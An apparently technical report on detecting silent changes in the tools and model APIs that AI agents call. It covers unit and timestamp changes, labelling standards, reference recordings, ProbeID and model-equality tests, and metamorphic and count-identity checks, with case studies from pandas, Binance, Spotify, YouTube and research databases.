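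Kennedy (1997), in *Relational Parametricity and Units of Measure*, proved that programs typed in this way behave the same whatever units their users choose. For example, a function f that turns a length into an area must satisfy f(kx) = k²f(x) for any positive k. The theorem also explains why the compiler can't detect an input labelled with the wrong unit. If someone labels a length in feet as metres, every later step is still consistent, but the area comes out about 10.8 times too large.

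### Unit errors in robot software

Ore, Detweiler and Elbaum (2017), in *Lightweight Detection of Physical Unit Inconsistencies without Program Annotations*, looked for unit errors in programs that mostly didn't declare units. Many robot programs exchange data through shared Robot Operating System (ROS) libraries, which specify units, such as metres for position. The researchers spent three to four days listing the units of 246 items in these libraries. Their program, Phriky, follows those units through each robot's code.

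Phriky checked 934,124 lines of code from 213 systems in under two hours and found inconsistencies in 11% of the systems. In one, the code for a robot called Romeo calculated a distance by adding metres to square metres. Its developers corrected the code as soon as the researchers asked about it.

Of the 46 reports that Phriky marked as high-confidence, 40 were right. The six false alarms all came from a geometric calculation in which the programmer deliberately stored square metres in a field meant for metres. Only 64 of the 171 low-confidence reports were right, mainly because the code contained numbers whose units Phriky could not determine. Overall, fewer than half of the 217 reports were right. Nobody knows how many errors Phriky missed, but Kate, Ore and colleagues (2018) noticed that it assigns units to only a small fraction of the physical quantities that programmers store outside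 the shared libraries.

A real unit inconsistency isn't always a bug. Ore and colleagues showed eight examples to ten robotics researchers, who called them problematic in 56% of their answers, possibly problematic in 34% and harmless in 10%. In *Is it a Bug?*, Canelas, Tabor and colleagues reviewed mismatches flagged by Phys, a later program of the same kind, and found that only a minority were ordinary programming mistakes, such as typing errors. Many were deliberate. For instance, code that steers a two-wheeled robot routinely combines its forward speed in metres per second with its turning rate in radians per second. The 11% therefore measures how often robot software breaks the rules of units, and only some of those violations make a robot misbehave.

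### Time units that changed between programs

Even a program that checks units perfectly loses them when it sends data elsewhere. F# discards units after compilation, according to Microsoft's *Units of Measure (F#)*. A weather service written in F# would send only the number 22.5, and the receiving program would have to assume Celsius. In Microsoft's *Units of measure in F#*, Kennedy argued that unit checking would in all likelihood have prevented the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter. But the thruster figures passed between two organisations in a file, so checking would have helped only if somebody had also tied the file's fields to the units in the specification.

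Timestamps provide two recent examples. Computers often store a time as the number of seconds, or fractions of a second, since the start of 1970. The Python library pandas, which many programs use for tables of data, previously stored times in nanoseconds by default. Version 3.0, released on 21 January 2026, switched to microseconds for most times that it reads from text, according to pandas' *What's new in 3.0.0* (2026). The column's type still records the unit, but converting the column to whole numbers discards it. The table shows the resulting numbers for 11:36 UTC on 22 March 2024.

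| pandas version | Time read from text | Time read from a number of seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Before 3.0 | 1,711,107,360,000,000,000 | 1,711,107,360,000,000,000 |
| 3.0 | 1,711,107,360,000,000 | 1,711,107,360 |
| 3.1 | 1,711,107,360,000,000 | 1,711,107,360,000,000 |

A program that still divides the new value parsed from text by a billion will place this time in January 1970. An error in a duration is harder to spot, because a delay of one hour becomes a believable 3.6 seconds.

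The pandas developers warned in their release notes that the whole numbers would be "1000x smaller", and explained in a separate announcement that nanoseconds had caused errors for dates before 1678 or after 2262. The third column changed again in October because storing times in whole seconds had led to unexpected rounding, according to pandas' *What's new in 3.1.0* (2026). But these notes are written for programmers who use pandas. If a tool's maintainer upgrades pandas and overlooks the warning, an agent that calls the tool receives different numbers without being told.

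Timestamps in the files of past spot trades published by the cryptocurrency exchange Binance have been in microseconds instead of milliseconds since 1 January 2025, according to a notice reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Binance Public Data*. Two weeks before that date, Binance had announced in its API change log that microseconds were optional in the API and milliseconds remained the default. In the forum thread *Timestamp format inconsistency in Historical archives*, a user who had expected the files to follow the same rule complained of "a whole class of bugs", and the reply pointed to the notice that accompanies the files. Binance had documented both rules, but someone who read only the API change log would have wrongly expected milliseconds in the files.

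A program that reads the new Binance timestamps as milliseconds will place them around the year 57,000. Python's standard date type reports an error for any year after 9999, but JavaScript accepts the date, so the same change can cause an error in one program and pass silently in another.

Some software guesses the unit from the size of the number. The data-checking library Pydantic does this to tell seconds from milliseconds, and *The curious case of Pydantic and the 1970s timestamps* shows that the guess can fail for old dates. The timestamp for the launch of Apollo 13 in April 1970 is about 8.7 billion milliseconds. The same number read as seconds gives a date in 2245.

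An operator can check the unit of recent Unix timestamps by counting their digits. Between September 2001 and November 2286, a timestamp has 10 digits in seconds, 13 in milliseconds, 16 in microseconds and 19 in nanoseconds. If all the data fall within that period, the digit count identifies the unit exactly, without a label, because each unit is 1,000 times the next. Celsius and Fahrenheit readings overlap too much for a similar check.

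### Standards for labelling values

Several fields have standard ways to send a value together with its unit. The Unified Code for Units of Measure (UCUM), widely used in medicine, gives every unit a code that a program can interpret and convert, such as "Cel" for Celsius and "[degF]" for Fahrenheit. Such codes matter for blood sugar, which some laboratories report in milligrams per decilitre and others in millimoles per litre. The same result is 90 in the first unit and about 5 in the second.

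Sensor Measurement Lists (SenML), an internet standard from 2018, defines a compact message with fields for a sensor's name, the unit, the time and the value. To save space, a sender can state the unit once for a whole series of readings. The unit is optional, and if it is missing, the recipient has to know it from the context.

The Climate and Forecast (CF) conventions, which climate scientists use for their data files, also cover what a value measures. For example, they have separate standard names for sea ice area and sea ice extent. Both are areas, but extent usually includes the whole of every map cell that is at least 15% ice, while area includes only the ice. Another entry can specify whether a temperature is an average or a maximum over the day.

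The Model Context Protocol does not require tools to use any of these standards, but a tool's author can add a unit field to the output schema and permit only the value "Cel". If the tool later starts labeling its readings "[degF]", validation fails, which reveals the change.

### One result as a bare number and as a record

Suppose a tool reports a river's level as 2.41, from a gauge whose zero mark is 61.2 metres above sea level. The table shows the same result as a record with six more fields. For each field, it gives an invented change that the field would reveal and the bare number an agent would receive afterwards.

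| Field | Content | Change that the field would reveal | Bare number afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Metres | Switch to feet | 7.91 |
| Quantity | Water level, 15-minute average | Switch to a daily average | 2.35 |
| Reference point | Zero mark of the gauge | Switch to height above sea level | 63.61 |
| Time of measurement | 30 November 2026, 09:00 UTC | Switch to last night's copy | 2.38 |
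| Source | Gauge on the north bank | Switch to a gauge upstream | 2.67 |
| Version | Processing software 3.2 | New calibration in version 3.3 | 2.44 |

Someone who knows the river would question 63.61 and probably 7.91. The other four numbers look like ordinary changes in the water level, so a reader needs the record to distinguish them from real ones.

The record does not help if the sensor drifts, as the one on NSIDC's satellite did, because all six fields stay the same. The version field is also less informative than the others, because a new version number shows that the software changed but not whether the change affected this result.

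### Wrong labels and missing context

A unit label is a claim by whoever attached it, and it can be wrong. For example, a developer may have hard-coded "Cel" into a wrapper because the underlying service used Celsius at the time. If the service switches to Fahrenheit, the tool will label a reading of 72.5°F as "Cel". This is worse than returning 72.5 with no unit, because the label gives the agent a reason to trust the number. Similarly, the fuel calculation for Air Canada Flight 143 would have passed a unit check if someone had entered the density of 1.77 pounds per litre as kilograms per litre. Before relying on a label, an operator should find out whether the original source sends it with each value or the wrapper adds it as a constant.

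Even a correct unit may not settle what a value means:

| Value | Two meanings with the same unit or dimension | What the record should add |
|---|---|---|
| 50 newton-metres | Torque on a bolt, or energy | Name of the quantity |
| 1,000 US dollars | At 2015 prices, or at today's | Year of the prices |
| 340 sales in a day | From midnight in London, or in Tokyo | Time zone |
| Height of 120 metres | Above sea level, or above the smooth model of the Earth used by GPS | Height datum (the zero surface) |
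| 4% unemployment | As counted, or adjusted for the season | Seasonal adjustment |
| 300 deliveries | Per day, or per month | Period |

The two height surfaces are up to about 100 metres apart, depending on the location. A type system that checks only units would let a program add torque to energy, because torque is measured in newton-metres and a joule equals one newton-metre. Robot software can have a similar problem with positions, which may be measured in metres from the robot's base or from a corner of the map. *PHYSFRAME* (2021) addresses this by treating these frames of reference as types and checking them.

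A currency amount needs a date as well as a currency code, because exchange rates change constantly. A temperature needs to be marked as either a reading or a difference, because the two convert differently from Celsius to Fahrenheit. A reading of 10 °C equals 50 °F, but a rise of 10 °C equals a rise of 18 °F, since the extra 32 degrees apply only to readings.

### Checking labels in the harness

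A label has no effect until software or a model acts on it. A language model can read "[degF]" in a result, but it may not act on it. Some agents in the experiments by Xu and colleagues similarly ignored visible evidence of a change.

It is safer for the harness to compare the labels with a stored list of what the agent's task assumes. For the river tool, the harness would require a level in metres above the gauge's zero mark, averaged over 15 minutes and measured less than an hour ago. It would also alert the operator to a new source or version. If the harness has a rule for converting a different unit, such as feet to metres, it can convert the value and record the conversion. These checks need no extra calls to the tool. They cause some false alarms, for example when a supplier starts to write "metre" instead of "m", but the operator can fix these by adding the new spelling to the list.

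The harness should treat a missing label as a failure. Otherwise, a supplier could drop the unit field in one release and change the unit in the next without failing the check. F# is equally strict. In an example on F# for Fun and Profit, a function that expects feet rejects both a value in inches and a plain 1.0 with no unit.

A field's name can also include the unit. If a tool's field is called "temperature_celsius", a supplier that switches to Fahrenheit must either rename the field or leave a name that is plainly wrong. Renaming it causes an obvious error in any program that requires the old name. Where a service lets the caller choose the unit, as Binance's API does for timestamps, the harness should always send the unit as an argument.

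## Repeating calls whose answers are already recorded

Because a label can be wrong, an operator may also want to test the value itself by repeating an earlier call whose answer should not have changed. Suppose a weather service once gave 4.1 as the average temperature in Oslo on 3 March 2019. If it now gives 39.4 for the same day, it has probably switched to Fahrenheit.

A reference recording is a stored set of such calls with trusted results. To make and use one, an operator takes these steps:

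1. Choose calls that resemble the agent's own and whose correct answers stay the same.
2. Run each call several times to see which parts of the result vary. Check the results against another source where possible, and store them with the date and the tool's version.
3. Write a rule that removes fields that always differ, such as timestamps and request numbers, and puts the other fields in a fixed order.
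4. Repeat the calls on a schedule, such as every night, and again before important work.
5. Apply the same rule to the new results, compare them with the stored ones, and keep both if they differ.

Checking against another source in step 2 helps keep existing faults out of the recording. Step 3 can hide changes in the fields it removes. For example, if the rule deletes a timestamp, the comparison will miss a switch from milliseconds to microseconds, so it is better to replace the timestamp with its number of digits.

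### Calls that make good references

The results in this table are invented.

| Kind of call | Example | Stored result | Change it would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed historical period | Rainfall in Oslo in May 2019 | 58 mm | Switch to inches or to another station |
| Physical constant or fixed conversion | One pound-force in newtons | 4.448 | Wrong conversion factor |
| Fixed test record | Priority of a task the operator created for testing | Highest | Reversed priority scale |
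| Boundary value | 5,000 rows from a closed archive | 5,000 rows | New limit of 1,000 rows |
| Omitted default | Marie Curie's papers, with no date range given | 60 papers | New default of the past twelve months |

A repeated call can reveal a change only if its result differs under the old and new behaviour. A reading of −40 cannot reveal a switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit, because the two scales agree there, and a rainfall of 0 is the same in millimetres and inches. Error messages also make weak references. In Chen and colleagues' ProbeID tests of real servers, 35 tools gave the same results on every repetition, but ten of those had answered every call with an error.

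### How many calls to record

If a change affects a share p of possible calls, one random call misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent random calls all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of detection, this must be at most 0.05, so:

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

For a 95% chance of detecting a change, 29 calls are needed if it shows on 10% of inputs, and 299 if it shows on 1%. If the change shows on none of the recorded inputs, repeating those calls cannot detect it.

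Chen and colleagues tested this relationship on a live tool that adds two numbers, using a substitute that gave wrong sums for about 30% of inputs. Eight random calls exposed the substitute in 93% of trials, close to the 94% that the formula predicts. Eight calls from a generator that included boundary values exposed it every time, but partly because the substitute was wrong on those values unusually often.

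The calculation assumes the operator draws the calls from the inputs that matter, so a log of the agent's past calls is a good place to start. Repeating the same 29 calls tomorrow doesn't improve the odds if the tool always gives the same answer to the same input. An operator can get wider coverage by recording several hundred calls and repeating a different random sample each night.

### ProbeID's distance and abstention rule

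Some results vary slightly from call to call, so a test for exact equality would raise constant false alarms. ProbeID instead scores each pair of stored and new results from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). The tool's behavioural distance from the recording is the average score over all calls.

Chen and colleagues designed ProbeID to pick out the approved tool from several candidates that may have identical descriptions but behave differently. It chooses the candidate with the smallest distance. The margin g is the least amount by which a wrong candidate's expected distance exceeds the right one's. With N candidates, the probability of a wrong choice is at most d if the number of independent random calls satisfies:

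m > (2/g²) ln(2N/d)

The formula follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average is far from its expected value. For m scores between 0 and 1, the probability that their average is off by g/2 or more is at most 2e^(−mg²/2). For N candidates, the probability that any average is that far off is at most 2Ne^(−mg²/2), and setting this bound equal to d gives the formula. If every average is off by less than g/2, the right candidate still has the smallest distance.

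For g = 0.5, N = 2 and d = 0.05, the formula gives 36 calls to each candidate. Raising N to 20 increases this to 54, but reducing g to 0.1 with two candidates increases it to 877. These numbers allow for random variation in the results. If a tool's results never vary randomly, five calls are enough to catch a change that affects half of its inputs with 97% probability.

ProbeID chooses no candidate if the nearest one is too far from the recording or the two nearest are too close to tell apart. An operator checking a single tool needs only the limit on distance. With d = 0.05, that limit is 0.24 above the tool's normal variation for 32 calls and 0.06 above it for 512 calls. Small changes can therefore go undetected. When Chen and colleagues altered the answers to about one input in twenty, 14 of 22 locally run tools stayed within the limit even after 512 calls.

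A change to one field of a long result also lowers a partial score only slightly. In a test of eight altered tools with 32 random calls, ProbeID's partial score accepted the altered tools 75% of the time, while a comparison that counted any difference as a full mismatch accepted them 0.6% of the time. Exact comparison is therefore better for tools whose results don't vary.

The researchers also connected an agent to altered servers and gave it 16 tasks. Wrong values reached the agent in 15 tasks without ProbeID and in nine with it. The remaining errors came from two tools whose recorded calls did not trigger the altered behavior. One computed the determinant of a stored matrix, but the automatically generated calls named matrices that had never been created, so the original and altered tools both replied that the matrix did not exist. The benchmark marked every task as successful in all versions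 of the experiment, so its scores did not reveal the wrong values.

### What changed on 16 real servers

In an eleven-week census of 59 tools, Chen and colleagues initially found differences in ten. They excluded three because the differences came from their own equipment, which left seven.

| Tools | What changed | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Three weather tools | Current conditions, forecast and air quality | Outside service reporting new weather |
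| Documentation recommender | Recommended pages | Outside service, cause unknown |
| Two file tools and one demonstration tool | Wording of error messages | Reinstallation on the measuring machine |
| Directory list of a file server (excluded) | A second directory appeared | Renaming on the measuring machine that left a link behind |
| Two tools for simulating faults (excluded) | Type of error from a closed connection | The researchers' test program |

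Running each call three times at the start helped separate changes from normal variation. After one day, 12 tools differed from the recording, but six differed no more than they had between the initial runs. In the later repetitions, only the recommender drifted steadily. The error messages changed once and then stayed the same, and the forecast's distance fluctuated between 0.48 and 0.71.

Chen and colleagues later applied a fixed limit to the final results, using exact comparison and at most 32 calls per tool. This test flagged only three of the seven changed tools. Three of the four it missed had a single recorded call each. With one call, the limit exceeds 1, the largest possible distance, so the test could not flag any change.

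### Tools that are language models

Some tools, such as translators and summarisers, are language models that an agent calls through an API. They may return a different answer to the same request each time, so the operator has to compare sets of answers instead of single ones.

A model can change while its name stays the same. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that only five of nine model providers documented a way to request a fixed version. DeepSeek has used the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 but has replaced the model behind it several times. DeepSeek's change log recorded an upgrade, but a program that checks only the name would miss it. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0 makes answers more repeatable but doesn't guarantee that the same model produces them.

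Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for this purpose. It collects answers to the same prompts from a trusted reference and from the API, and measures how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which their text matches. It then calculates:

difference = average similarity within the reference set + average similarity within the API set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

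If the same model produced both sets of answers, the measured difference between them should be close to zero. To find out how large a difference chance alone can produce, the test can shuffle all the answers into two random groups many times and recalculate the difference each time. It reports a change if the original difference is larger than nearly all the differences between shuffled groups.

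With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test detected altered models in a median of 77.4% of simulated trials. Some of these models had been altered to save money by storing their numbers at lower precision. In summer 2024, the test flagged 11 of 31 commercial services that ran Meta's Llama models because their answers differed from those of the published models. Each service was compared with the published model at one point in time, so the results don't show whether any service had changed. To detect changes, an operator can use earlier answers from the same API as the reference. A detected difference doesn't necessarily mean the answers are worse, because the size of the difference was only moderately related to the difference in accuracy on coding tasks.

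Each audit cost less than a dollar, but frequent audits add up. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, estimated that running Gao and colleagues' test hourly would cost $146 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $0.14 for their own method. They send the letter "x", request one token (a word or piece of a word) and record the probabilities the model assigns to the most likely tokens. Even a small change to a model tends to shift these probabilities.

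Over more than four months, the researchers checked 189 model endpoints (addresses that each serve one model) and found 37 suspected changes. No provider confirmed any of them, so the number of false alarms is unknown. Two providers said they could not share details, and one of these, Nebius AI, added that it made changes regularly. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through the gateway OpenRouter returned the probabilities.

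A later method needs only the text of the answer. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts to which a model gives different first tokens at temperature 0 because two tokens are almost equally likely. A tiny change in the model can make one of them likelier, so that only that token appears. But when the two are equally likely, three answers from an unchanged model will also be identical a quarter of the time, so the researchers averaged over five prompts and counted only shifts that lasted at least four days. They found eight changes among 53 endpoints in 23 days. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to another.

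These methods detect that something changed, but not what changed or whether it matters. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) reports large differences in the same named model's stability, between providers and within a single provider. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) cautions that matching behaviour doesn't prove that two services run the same model.

### Faults that Anthropic's tests missed

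Even a company that runs its own models can miss a change in them. In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* described faults that had lowered the quality of its Claude models since August. From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer texts. After a routine load-balancing change, the share of misrouted requests reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. Another fault sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

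Users complained before Anthropic's tests showed a problem. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, it takes 373 random calls to have a 95% chance of catching at least one, compared with 18 calls if 16% do. Even a misrouted call could pass the test, because the models often recovered from isolated mistakes. Follow-up requests also tended to go to the same server as the first, so making many test calls in one conversation would have revealed little more than making a single call. Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive tests and planning to run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

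In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* described a bug in its coding agent that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, but only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A test that starts a new session for every call cannot trigger this bug, however many calls it makes. Anthropic did not catch the bug through code reviews, automated tests or use by its own staff, and needed more than a week to find the cause.

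### Costs, side effects and outdated recordings

Frequent checks can require far more calls than the agent itself makes. In one run of Chen and colleagues' agent experiment with unaltered servers, ProbeID made 135,111 test calls while the agent made 1,417. In a similar run, exact comparison with at most 32 calls per check reduced the test calls to 8,846. A version that stops as soon as the evidence is clear caught complete changes in local tools after an average of eight calls instead of 512.

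Outside services are slower and may charge for each call. Checking a weather tool with 96 calls took about four minutes. At two cents each, 29 calls a day would cost about $212 a year. Test calls may also count towards the same rate limit as the agent's calls, so an operator should spread them over the day. The provider's terms may restrict testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine model providers had clauses that limited benchmarking or could discourage outside evaluation.

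Repeating a call can also change the tool's state. Chen and colleagues tested a counter that adds 1 at every call and returns the total. Its second set of results differed completely from the first, although the tool itself had not changed. Starting a fresh copy of the server for each set solved this and let ProbeID distinguish the counter from one that added 2. If the operator has no test copy that can be reset, a recording should contain only calls that read data, never ones that send messages or make payments.

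A provider that recognises the test calls can treat them differently from other calls. A cache may also accidentally hide a change by returning the old answer to a repeated call while new calls reach the changed tool. Drawing the test calls from a large set of recorded calls makes both problems less likely.

A recording also goes out of date when the provider makes a legitimate improvement. In Chen and colleagues' tests, rewording error messages alone caused ProbeID to reject all 16 tools whose answers changed as a result. The operator should then review the difference, record new results and keep the old ones with their dates. If a program automatically replaced the recording after every mismatch, later checks would treat a silent change as correct.

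## Checking consistency when the right answer is unknown

Repeating old calls tests a tool only on questions whose answers the operator has recorded, but an agent mostly asks new ones. *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, by Liu, Kuo and colleagues, defines an oracle as anything that can verify the result of a test. The oracle problem arises when no oracle exists or using one takes too many resources. For example, an operator who asks a property service how many flats are for rent in Oslo can't tell whether 412 is right. But the operator can make a second call that counts only the flats with a balcony, and check that the result is no higher than 412.

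### Metamorphic and property-based testing

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) turned this idea into a method in *Metamorphic Testing*. They take an ordinary call and its result, then make further calls whose results must have a known relation to the first, called a metamorphic relation. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, nobody can easily confirm that a route is the shortest. But suppose the program reports a shortest route of 70 km from X to Y, through V. If every road is two-way, the shortest route from Y to X must also be 70 km, and the shortest distances from X to V and from V to Y must add up to 70 km. Both tests exposed a mistake in one program's line for updating distances.

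The method was meant for daily use as well as for testing before release. In daily use, the extra calls must not change the live database.

In property-based testing, the tester writes a rule that every result must satisfy, and a program generates the inputs. *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) describes a tool that tries 100 random inputs by default. One rule in the paper is that reversing a list twice gives back the original list.

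QuickCheck also tested a false rule, that reversing two joined lists gives the same result as reversing each one and joining them in the same order. It found a counterexample on its first attempt, the lists (2) and (−2, 1). Joining and then reversing them gives (1, −2, 2), but reversing each one and then joining them gives (2, 1, −2). The program was working correctly even though it broke the rule, so an operator should confirm a new rule before blaming a tool for breaking it.

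Random inputs may also test very little. In an example run of a rule about sorted lists, 49 of the 100 lists were empty and only 19 had more than one element. Testing a search service with random words has a similar problem, because many searches return nothing and most relations hold when every result is empty.

### Relations for common tools

| Relation | Example | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
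| A narrower filter returns no more records | Hotels within 5 km and within 10 km | Filter that adds records |
| A filter and its negation add up to the whole | Papers in English and papers not in English | Ignored filter |
| Changing a filter's value changes the result | Papers from 2019 and from 2020 | Ignored filter |
| Pages do not overlap | Records 1–100 and 101–200 | Repeated records |
| Page size and sort order do not change the total | 20 and 50 records per page | Lost records |
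| Stating the default is the same as leaving it out | "All years" and no date range | Changed default |
| A round trip returns the start | 20 °C to Fahrenheit and back | Error in one direction of a conversion |

Comparing a call that omits a setting with one that explicitly uses the old default is especially useful for detecting a silent change. This requires no stored results, only a record of the old default. For example, if a search without dates starts to cover only the past twelve months, its results will no longer match those of a search that specifies all years.

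*Metamorphic Testing of RESTful Web APIs* (Segura, Parejo and colleagues, 2018) sorts the expected relations between API results into six patterns. Two results may have to be identical, contain the same items in any order, have no items in common, or differ only in specified fields. One result may have to contain another, or several may together have to make up the full set. An operator can go through a tool's arguments one at a time and check which patterns apply.

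Language models can propose relations and write the test code. The multi-agent system in *Multi-Agent LLM-based Metamorphic Testing for REST APIs* (2026) did both, producing working tests for two real services. In practice, however, many such tests stop before the comparison because the server crashes or doesn't match its specification.

### The count identity

Suppose a catalogue holds 400 records. Of these, 120 meet condition A and 30 meet both A and B, so 90 must meet A and not B. If N stands for the count a tool returns:

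N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

Dip and colleagues call this the count identity. To check an answer of 30, the harness queries the same tool for the other two counts. The table shows how various faults would affect the check if 100 of the 400 records meet B.

| Behaviour of the tool | A | A and B | A and not B | Do the parts add up to A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 120 | 30 | 90 | Yes |
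| Ignores B | 120 | 120 | 120 | No, 240 |
| Reads "and" as "or" | 120 | 190 | 330 | No, 520 |
| Reports at most 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | No, 40 |
| Ignores "not" | 120 | 30 | 30 | No, 60, although 30 is right |
| Counts "batch 10" as "batch 1" | 120 | 45 | 75 | Yes, although 45 is wrong |
| Searches last month's copy | 100 | 22 | 78 | Yes, although all three are out of date |

An old copy of a database passes consistency checks because its counts were correct when it was made and still agree with one another. A tool that misreads a condition the same way in every call also passes. Dip and colleagues built a service designed to return false counts that added up, and the full check caught only 2.8% of its answers.

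This form of the identity tests only whether the tool applies condition B. A tool that ignored A instead would return 400, 100 and 300, which add up. To catch that fault, the harness has to repeat the check with A negated. The tool would then return 100 for "B", 100 for "A and B" and 100 for "B and not A", which don't add up.

The identity is a simple version of a method for testing databases. Rigger and Su (2020), in *Finding Bugs in Database Systems via Query Partitioning*, split a query into parts and compared the combined results with the result of the whole query. They used three parts because a database condition can be true, false or unknown. For example, if 10 of the 120 records have no value for B, they match neither "B" nor "not B". The two counts might then be 30 and 80, and the simple identity would raise a false alarm. A third query for records without a value returns the missing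 10.

Rigger and Su found 175 bugs in databases including MySQL and SQLite, and developers fixed 125 of them, according to It Will Never Work in Theory's *Finding Bugs in Database Systems via Query Partitioning* (2021). In 77 cases, the fault was in the database's logic and caused no error or crash.

### Broken relations at Spotify and YouTube

Segura and colleagues wrote 20 relations for Spotify's API and 40 for YouTube's, and ran 4,720 tests. The services broke 21 of the relations. The researchers traced these failures to 11 problems, and the services' developers or other users confirmed ten of them.

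| Search | First call | Related call | What should have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotify albums, "redhouse" | 21 albums, at 20 per page | 27 albums, with larger pages | Same total |
| Spotify albums, "banana boat" | 35 albums | 45 albums when limited to those playable in Spain | No more than 35 |
| Spotify albums, "mended" | 27 albums | 1 that also matches "with" and 25 that do not | Parts add up to 27 |
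| YouTube videos, "mistrustfully" | 46 videos | 4 videos when sorted by date | Same videos |

The "redhouse" case was a silent change. Spotify's developers said it was a side effect of an earlier repair, and they fixed it two weeks after the researchers reported it. For most of the other problems, nobody established whether the service had ever worked correctly. A broken relation shows that something is wrong now, but not when it started. An operator who runs the same checks every week and keeps the results can often tell when, because a relation that held in October and fails in November points to a change.

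Sorting YouTube results by date or another criterion broke the relation in 99.5% of tests, and YouTube marked the problem as one it would not fix. Segura and colleagues suspected that YouTube leaves out some results to respond faster. A relation that nearly always fails can't be used to detect new changes, but its failures do show the operator that an agent shouldn't treat YouTube's search results as a complete list.

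### A survey of 15 research services

A survey of 15 public research APIs by Dip and colleagues provides the clearest recent evidence on ignored filters. They sent each service a search without a filter, the same search with the correct filter, and two or three versions with a plausible but wrong filter name. In the gene database of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), for example, a caller selects human genes by writing "human[orgn]" in the search text. A caller who sends "organism=human" as a separate argument gets matching genes from every species.

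The table shows five of the ten services that ignored at least one wrong name.

| Service | Count with misnamed filter | Correct count | Times too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChEMBL (drug-like molecules) | 2,921,148 | 4,225 | 691 |
| UniProtKB (proteins) | 55,460 | 666 | 83 |
| NCBI gene | 37,885 | 1,567 | 24 |
| GitHub search | 55,661 | 17,225 | 3.2 |
| iNaturalist (wildlife sightings) | 18,185 | 11,212 | 1.6 |

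A chemist might question a count of 2.9 million molecules, but few people would notice that a count of 18,185 sightings should be 11,212. The remaining five of the 15 services returned an error for the wrong names. One of these five, ClinicalTrials.gov, still had a silent fault because it shortened an oversized page without any notice. In total, 11 services had a silent fault.

The value-swap check repeats a search with a different value for the filter. If changing "human" to "mouse" leaves the count at 37,885, the service is probably ignoring the filter. This check caught 26 of the 28 ignored filter names, missing one at Zenodo and one at DataCite. It resembles SilentProbe's three-call comparison, which leaves the argument out instead of changing its value.

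Checking the filter's name against the service's published list of arguments can catch a misnamed filter before the call, without any extra queries, but it misses mistakes in the filter's value. Europe PMC, GitHub and iNaturalist all ignored a badly written value, such as an invalid date, in an otherwise correct filter. The count identity or the value-swap check flagged all 15 searches with such a mistake and none of the 15 correct versions.

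These checks suit tools that return lists much better than tools that return a single result. Dip and colleagues read the documentation of 13 of the services and found that all 43 search and list operations allowed at least one exact check, meaning one that a correct tool always passes under the stated assumptions. Only 5 of the 16 operations that fetch a single record by its identifier allowed one. A weather tool that returns one temperature for Oslo also offers little to compare.

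### Why a change of unit can pass

If a route tool switches from kilometres to miles, every distance it returns is multiplied by about 0.621. The table shows the effect on a route from X to Y through V (30 km to V, then 40 km to Y) and on the direct 60 km road from X to Y.

| Relation | In kilometres | In miles | Still holds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two legs add up to the route | 30 + 40 = 70 | 18.6 + 24.9 = 43.5 | Yes |
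| The first leg is shorter than the second | 30 < 40 | 18.6 < 24.9 | Yes |
| The direct road is no longer than the detour (triangle inequality) | 60 ≤ 70 | 37.3 ≤ 43.5 | Yes |
| One degree of latitude is about 111 km | 111 | 69 | No |

The first three relations still hold when all the values are multiplied by the same positive factor k. If a + b = c, then ka + kb = kc, and multiplying both sides of an inequality by k doesn't change its direction. The reversed trip and the split trip from the 1998 example pass for the same reason. Kennedy's theorem about units rests on the same fact, that a calculation with consistent units works equally well whichever units it uses.

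Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies each reading by 1.8 and adds 32, which breaks sums but preserves order and averages. For example, 10 °C and 20 °C average 15 °C, and the same readings in Fahrenheit, 50 °F and 68 °F, average 59 °F, which equals 15 °C. A check that compares a monthly average with the daily readings would therefore pass despite the switch.

Segura and colleagues ran into this limitation when they planted 317 small errors in four student-written services. Their relations caught 302. Eight of the 15 missed errors changed the original result and the related one in the same way. The researchers regard this as a limitation of metamorphic testing itself, so adding more relations of the same kind would not help.

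A relation can catch a change of unit only if it includes a known absolute value, such as the length of a degree of latitude. Another option is to compare the tool's road distance with the straight-line distance calculated from the coordinates of the two places, because no road can be shorter. Oslo and Bergen are about 305 km apart in a straight line and roughly 460 km by road. If the tool switched to miles, it would return 286, which is too short to be the road distance in kilometres. The check also works on new routes, but it would miss the switch if the road were more than 1.61 times as long as the straight line.

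The same approach works for a search radius. Segura and colleagues asked YouTube for videos recorded within 100 km of New York and received one whose coordinates were 212 km away. If a service started treating the radius as miles, this check would reveal the change as soon as a result fell between 100 and 161 km from the centre.

### Assumptions behind an exact check

| Assumption | What happens if it is false | Remedy |
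|---|---|---|
| Every record has a value for the filter | The two parts fall short of the whole | Count records without a value separately |
| Totals are exact | Estimates may not add up | Fetch and count the records, if there are few |
| The data do not change between calls | Counts differ although the tool works | Repeat the first call at the end, and start again if its result has changed |
| The tool understands "not" | The check fires on a correct count | Test "not" on a few known records |
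| The swapped values match different numbers of records | A working filter appears to be ignored | Try a third value |

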